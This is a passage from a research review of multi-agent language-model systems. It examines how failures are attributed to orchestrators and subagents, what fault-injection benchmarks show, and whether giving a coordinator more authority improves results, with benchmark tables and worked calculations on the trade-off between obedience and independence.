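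EMFA traces the wrong answer back to the steps that supplied its information, noting where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents kept working without progress. EMFA then selects up to four candidate steps from these results and has a model judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. Some of its rules address disregard directly. One distinguishes the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that carried it out, and another distinguishes a wrong instruction from a failure to follow a valid one. But the published accuracy covers all kinds of failure together, so it doesn't show how well those rules work.

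Neither EMFA nor the experts reran the systems to test the corrections, so the 74.1% measures agreement with expert opinion about what would have happened.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on other data. It trained a small model on TracerTraj, a set of failed runs that *AgenTracer* (2026) labelled through replays and planted errors. On TracerTraj's test runs, the model found the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, which it had not seen in training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. Giving its guesses to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

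These methods can help a developer decide where to look first, but they are unreliable for counting the failures caused by disregard, because the count depends on which kinds of mistakes a method makes. A quarter of EMFA's attributions on Magentic-One were wrong. If most of those errors were mix-ups between the orchestrator and its subagents, the count could be badly off even though most attributions were correct.

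### What the full trace adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, so nobody can tell an agent that ignored an instruction from one that never got it. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be attributed reliably from the outputs alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark keeps the inputs. It contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The study measured how much attribution accuracy fell when parts of the trace were withheld. The attribution method was an agent that could search the trace and was given the correct answer to the task.

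| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the agents' settings or the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the full trace raised agent accuracy by 22% and step accuracy by 76%. These are relative increases, equal to about 12 and 13 percentage points. Letting the method re-run the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but raised agent accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without access to the task's correct answer, even the version with re-runs found the right step only 27.6% of the time.

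### When the experts disagree

The low scores may partly reflect the demand for a single answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to annotate 289 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The experts worked independently and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explaining why and describing what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the failure step in up to about 60% of cases.

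Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how a good run should go. In the published example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, and so blames an earlier step than another analyst, who thinks it could reasonably have started with code. Similarly, an observer who expects subagents to follow orders might blame the first departure from the plan, while one who expects them to use judgment might blame the plan itself.

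In and colleagues conclude that the experts' answers can all be valid. They also find that language models, when asked several times, produce a range of answers that matches the experts' range well. They attribute the models' poor results on Who&When to the benchmark's single answer key. That is plausible, although a benchmark that accepts more answers is also easier to satisfy, and the experts' disagreement doesn't prove that they are all right. Re-running the system with each expert's correction would show which corrections make the run succeed. If several do, as in the tax example, the experts have found different decisive steps and disagree only about which one to blame.

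Experts seem to agree more when they share a definition. TraceElephant's annotators looked for one responsible agent and one decisive step. Before discussing any cases, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. By comparison, MAST's annotators began at a kappa of 0.24.

Model judges disagree too. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The models often agreed on whether a response was right but disagreed on the type of failure. For example, when asked about an Indian politician, one system replied that its tools could not determine the person's country. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as an empty answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classed it as a wrong fact. The judges were not choosing a responsible agent or step, and they lacked signals such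 as timeouts, so the result mainly shows that failure labels depend on the judge.

The same study describes a failure that does look like one agent's disregard. In Plan-and-Execute, an executor carries out the plan and a replanner decides whether the work is finished. In some runs, the executor returned the correct answer, but the replanner kept rejecting it until time ran out. If nothing earlier was wrong, the decisive error is the replanner's first rejection. The replanner acted too independently, but it had authority over the plan, and stricter obedience from the executor would not have helped.

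### Planting the error

Researchers can avoid much of the argument about causes by creating the failure themselves. In fault injection, they introduce a known error at a known point in a working system and watch what happens.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses this method to build a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. The researchers replay the start of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they keep only the errors that turn success into failure, so each labeled error has been shown to change the outcome. Planted errors can be artificial, however, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues that can help a judge guess the label. Because the researchers choose which errors to plant, the benchmark also doesn't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary work.

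Fault injection can also measure how far an error spreads. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of calculations in which later stages use earlier results. They planted five kinds of fault in the prompts, with 30 runs for each:

| Planted fault | Runs with a correct final result |
|---|---|
| A tool that fails | 100% |
| An ambiguous assignment | 30% |
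| A corrupted value in the context | 0% |
| Conflicting results from subagents | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% |

When the tool failed, Claude did the calculation by hand. The last three faults corrupted every later stage, and retrying reproduced them. Across all the faults except tool failures, an error spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. Some of this growth is to be expected, because a wrong number used in the next calculation usually makes that result wrong too. The experiment also used one agent to simulate the whole chain, so it provides little evidence about how separate agents treat each other.

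In a follow-up test that is more informative about deference, the researchers gave Claude permission to correct suspicious values. In one version, they also gave it the trusted value from the previous stage. Claude recovered from 67% of the faults with the trusted value and 8% without it. Permission was of little use when Claude had nothing to check the input against, so most of the uncorrected errors don't look like excess deference.

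### An experiment that would separate the two faults

To find out whether subagents are too independent or too deferential, researchers could run each task twice from the same point, once with a correct instruction from the orchestrator and once with a deliberately wrong one of similar length and tone, keeping everything else unchanged. They would record whether the subagent followed the instruction and whether the run succeeded.

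In the tax review, the orchestrator would name the correct 2026 file in one version and the 2024 file by mistake in the other. The shop's folder would contain both files, so the subagent could discover the mistake. A subagent that ignored the 2026 file would be too independent, and one that accepted the 2024 file would be too deferential.

Suppose the experiment covers 200 tasks, and the subagent follows 180 of the right instructions and 120 of the wrong ones. In the notation used earlier, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. The subagent is much worse at resisting wrong instructions than at following right ones, but the two faults still cause equal numbers of errors when the share of wrong instructions is:

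(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *b*) = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 14%

If the orchestrator is wrong less often than that, excess independence causes more errors than deference, even though this subagent follows most wrong instructions. If 5% of 1,000 instructions were wrong, the subagent would make 95 errors from independence and 30 from deference. The experiment would therefore need a companion study of how often real orchestrators give wrong instructions.

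Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **No instruction.** A subagent might choose the 2026 file anyway. Without this control, the researchers could mistake coincidence for obedience.
- **No evidence.** In some runs, the 2026 file would be missing and nothing would reveal the date of the other. Following the wrong instruction would then be the orchestrator's fault alone.
- **Forced compliance.** Where the subagent departed from a right instruction, the researchers would return to that step, make it comply and let the run continue. The change in the success rate would show what the departure cost, since some departures are harmless.
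- **A different source.** The same sentence could come from a peer or a tool instead of the orchestrator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim far more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared as their own thought.

Returning a run to exactly the same step is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test system at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number stream that determined when a tool would fail, and saving that position removed every difference. A language model adds more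 randomness, so researchers would also need to repeat each version many times.

None of the experiments described so far combines a real orchestrator, controlled variation in whether its instructions were right, and a record of whether the subagent complied. Qu, Fu and Hu came close by varying whether the advice was right, but it came from scripted peers with no authority. Huang and colleagues' clinical experiment kept the bad advice fixed and changed only the adviser's standing. Liu and colleagues compared complete and incomplete plans, but for a single agent without a coordinator. In the building-energy study, Jiang, Xu and Dong recorded whether subagents followed a real orchestrator, but did not control the quality of its plans.

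## Does giving the coordinator more authority help?

Giving the coordinator more authority sometimes helps, but the gains have been modest, and on some tasks central control made the results much worse. The changes that helped also improved how the work was checked, so the gains may not come from the added authority. If excess independence were the main reason that multi-agent systems fail, a stronger coordinator should prevent most of the failures, and so far none has.

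### ChatDev with a stronger chief executive

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, which had originally solved 8 of 32 tasks. New prompts meant to let only superiors end a discussion raised the score to 11. A loop that ran until the chief technology officer (CTO) agent approved the work or the rounds ran out raised it to 13, repairing a net 5 of the original 24 failures.

The new prompts did much more than settle who could end a discussion:

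| Agent | Main changes in the new prompt |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | May make final decisions and end conversations |
| CTO | Reports to the chief executive |
| Programmer | Reports to a superior; must meet the customer's specifications and quality standards |
| Code reviewer | Reports to a superior; must find bugs and enforce coding standards |
| Tester | Reports to a superior; must check edge cases and avoid superficial tests |

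The researchers made the change because the chief product officer agent often ended discussions early, but they published no new prompt for that agent. None of the new prompts they did publish forbids junior agents from ending a discussion. If the researchers enforced that rule, they must have done so in ChatDev's software or in an unpublished prompt.

The paper also gives two explanations for the same gain of 9.4 percentage points. Its introduction credits the chief executive's final say, and a later passage credits better role specifications "alone". The main text attributes the loop's gain of 15.6 points to an added check of the program against the task's objective, while the appendix describes a new structure built around the CTO's approval. The loop gave the CTO a veto, but it also gave the programmer more attempts. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed one version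 with only the new authority, another with only the new checks, and a third that repeated the work without anyone's approval.

Even the larger gain could be due to chance. At best, the looped version solved all 8 tasks that the original solved, plus 5 more. If each changed result was equally likely to be better or worse, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. For the three extra tasks solved with the new prompts, the probability is 25%.

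On HumanEval, a benchmark where each problem requires one short function, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the loop. These gains look small partly because the original had few failures to repair. The loop removed 18% of the failures on HumanEval and 21% on the 32 larger tasks. Writing one short function leaves a chief executive little to coordinate, so the similar benefit on both benchmarks suggests that the extra rounds of review mattered more than the hierarchy.

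### A verifier with the last word

The same researchers also changed AG2's mathematics system in two ways, only one of which involved authority. The first was the revised prompt described earlier, which told the assistant to verify its solution and to report missing data. The second replaced the assistant with three agents. One reasoned through the problem, and another wrote code to solve it. The third, a verifier, compared their answers and was the only agent that could end the conversation.

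They ran each version six times on the same 200 problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| New prompt, no new authority | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| Verifier with sole authority to end | 85.50 | 88.83 |

With GPT-4, the verifier added less than one point, and a Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.4. A difference at least that large would arise about 40% of the time if the two versions were equally good. With GPT-4o, both changes gave a p-value of 0.03. That is the lowest value the paired form of the test can produce with six repetitions, so it is consistent with a gain in every repetition. But every repetition used the same problems, so the test can't show whether the gains would carry over to other problems.

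The verifier's prompt also gave it authority as well as checking duties. The verifier had to wait for both solutions and reject any answer that relied on an assumed number. If the answers conflicted, it could choose the better-supported one or reopen the discussion. Even so, the version with the verifier never did better than the version with the new prompt, which gave no agent more authority.

Cemri and colleagues conclude from the failure labels that, in both systems, changing the structure worked better than changing the prompts. AG2's accuracy doesn't support that conclusion. A language model assigned the labels, and a run with fewer of them can still end in a wrong answer.

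### A coordinator or a discussion among equals?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested authority on a wider range of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same overall computing budget, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
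- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task, reviews the subagents' work over several rounds and combines it.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate as equals until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages with each other.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The current version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none released after 2025. The table shows the average success rate in percent on five of the six benchmarks.

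| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, central control lowered success from 34% to 28%, while independent agents reached 35%. Each combination had only 20 tasks on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench, so small differences on either benchmark are weak evidence.

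Teams with an orchestrator beat independent agents on all five benchmarks in the table. They beat teams of equals on two and lost to them on three, and none of those gaps was larger than about five points. Agents evidently benefit when an agent compares their work, but the results give little sign that the agent doing so needs authority over them.

Central control helped most with financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. One agent could study news and regulation, a second the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects one after another and often didn't study any of them in enough depth.

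In PlanCraft, central control halved the success rate. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The subagents did what they were told, so stricter obedience would not have helped.

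The fixed budget made the damage worse. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and messages between agents used up some of the text budget that could have gone into solving the problem. A developer willing to pay for more computing might see less damage.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Central control lowered success on all three benchmarks where a single agent exceeded that rate. It clearly helped on only one of the three benchmarks below that rate, so a coordinator may not help even when a single agent leaves room for improvement.

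### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

The study's first version reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures seem to make a strong case for central control. The current version still reports them, but it now separates two kinds of amplification. The simpler one compares failed tasks:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

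The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the traces. It can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks, because the single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks on average, and even a team that failed every task would fail only about 1.9 times as many.

Kim and colleagues estimate task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column below shows the slightly lower values that the formula gives for their average success rates.

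| Arrangement | Average success | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

According to the paper, these averages cover all six benchmarks, but the figures for single agents and centralised teams match the averages of the original four. The trace-level figures are also unchanged from the first version.

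Teams of equals look much worse than teams with an orchestrator on trace-level amplification, yet they solved slightly more tasks. The measure is also hard to interpret for independent agents, which have by far the highest amplification but no recorded coordination failures, because they don't coordinate at all. In the researchers' statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (*p* = 0.66).

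The rates of particular errors are easier to compare:

| Type of error | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulating calculation errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Teams with an orchestrator had the lowest error rates, or tied for them, but teams of equals who challenged each other achieved about 70% to 100% of the same reduction. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to cross-checking, which doesn't require the power to give orders. Hybrid teams, which combined both arrangements, had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for teams with an orchestrator alone.

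### Binding plans and good plans

In their building-energy experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied how much the orchestrator decided. In two of the three modes, the one-stage and two-stage planning described earlier, the orchestrator chose each specialist's tools and settings. In the third, decentralised mode, the orchestrator still ordered the tasks and assigned them to specialists, but the specialists chose their own tools and settings.

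Each mode had 1,325 runs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show how closely the runs matched the researchers' expected solutions.

| Measure | Two-stage central | Decentralised | One-stage central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Choice of specialists | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Order of steps | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Settings | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The decentralised mode gave specialists the most freedom, yet its average score was within about 4 points of the best mode's and far above that of one-stage planning. If specialists' independence were the main problem, this mode should have done worst. The two central modes gave the orchestrator the same authority, but their average scores differed by 43 points. How the orchestrator prepared its plan affected average scores about ten times as much as whether it or the specialists chose the tools.

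Even the 4-point lead may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers set the expected tools and steps in advance, so a specialist that found another valid way to do the job would have lost points. But central planning did save time. The decentralised mode took about 36% longer than two-stage planning because each specialist had to work out for itself which tools to use.

Even with one-stage planning, accuracy could exceed 90% when gpt-4o-mini was the orchestrator. If it averaged 90%, the four smaller orchestrators must have averaged only about 10%. They probably had trouble processing the descriptions of all 72 tools at once, and a current model might plan well from the full list.

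Jiang and colleagues advise developers to give the orchestrator the strongest model. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company for web research, teams with strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator for all three companies. With Claude models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 32% when every agent was strong.

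The two studies used different models, but the tasks may also explain the disagreement. In the building experiment, most of the work was choosing the right tools and settings, and the orchestrator did this in the central modes. In web research, the subagents had to find the answer themselves, and an orchestrator could not put it in their instructions.

### When would perfect obedience pay?

Suppose a designer could make a subagent follow every instruction. It would then make an error whenever the instruction was wrong. In the earlier notation (*p* for the share of instructions that are right, and *a* and *b* for the shares of right and wrong ones that the subagent currently follows), perfect obedience reduces the number of errors only if:

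*p* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The left side is the share of instructions that are right but that the subagent currently ignores. The right side is the share that are wrong and that it currently resists. A more obedient subagent would do better on the first group but worse on the second.

Take the subagent from the earlier example, which follows 90% of right instructions and 60% of wrong ones. Perfect obedience helps it only if the orchestrator is right more than 80% of the time:

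| Right instructions out of 1,000 | Errors now | Errors with perfect obedience |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 125 | 50 |
| 800 | 200 | 200 |
| 700 | 250 | 300 |

A subagent that is better at resisting wrong instructions would lose more by becoming perfectly obedient. If it followed only 20% of wrong instructions, perfect obedience would help only if the orchestrator were correct more than about 89% of the time.

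The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the subagent always has the evidence to recognise a wrong instruction. When the subagent lacks that evidence, there is less to lose by obeying. The calculation also leaves out the value of objections. A subagent that reports a conflict between its instruction and the price file gives the orchestrator a chance to correct the plan for every agent, and perfect obedience would remove that chance.

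Different ways of strengthening a coordinator can therefore have opposite effects. Reminding single agents of a sound plan helped them fix more bugs, whereas praising a mistaken senior doctor led to the wrong treatment in every run. Ideally, a designer would raise *a* without raising *b*, for example by letting the orchestrator make the final decision but requiring subagents to report any evidence against it.

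### Requests that are only half clear

A coordinator's authority to divide the work also helps little when it isn't clear how to divide it. Huang and colleagues asked an allocator agent to assign parts of a market report on a new coffee shop to three workers. The allocator could leave workers idle and was told not to assign overlapping jobs. The researchers wrote three versions of the request, from fairly clear to open-ended, and ran each version three times with the request visible to the workers and three times with it hidden. GPT-5 then rated how much of the work the agents had duplicated, on a scale from 1 to 10.

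Performance was worst with the moderately ambiguous request. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents can follow a clear division of labor or organize themselves when there is none, but that partial instructions interfere with their attempts to adapt. On this view, a designer should either specify the division fully or leave it to the agents.

The extra duplication could have a simpler explanation, because the three requests also differed in how many workers they needed. The clearest request strongly implied three workers, the moderately ambiguous one needed only two by the researchers' estimate, and the open-ended one had no obvious number. The allocator could have created duplicate work by giving a spare worker something to do. The roles in the agents' prompts stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested unclear requests rather than unclear roles. Testing a clear request that needed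 only two of the three workers would help distinguish the explanations. If the agents still duplicated work, the spare worker would be the more likely cause.
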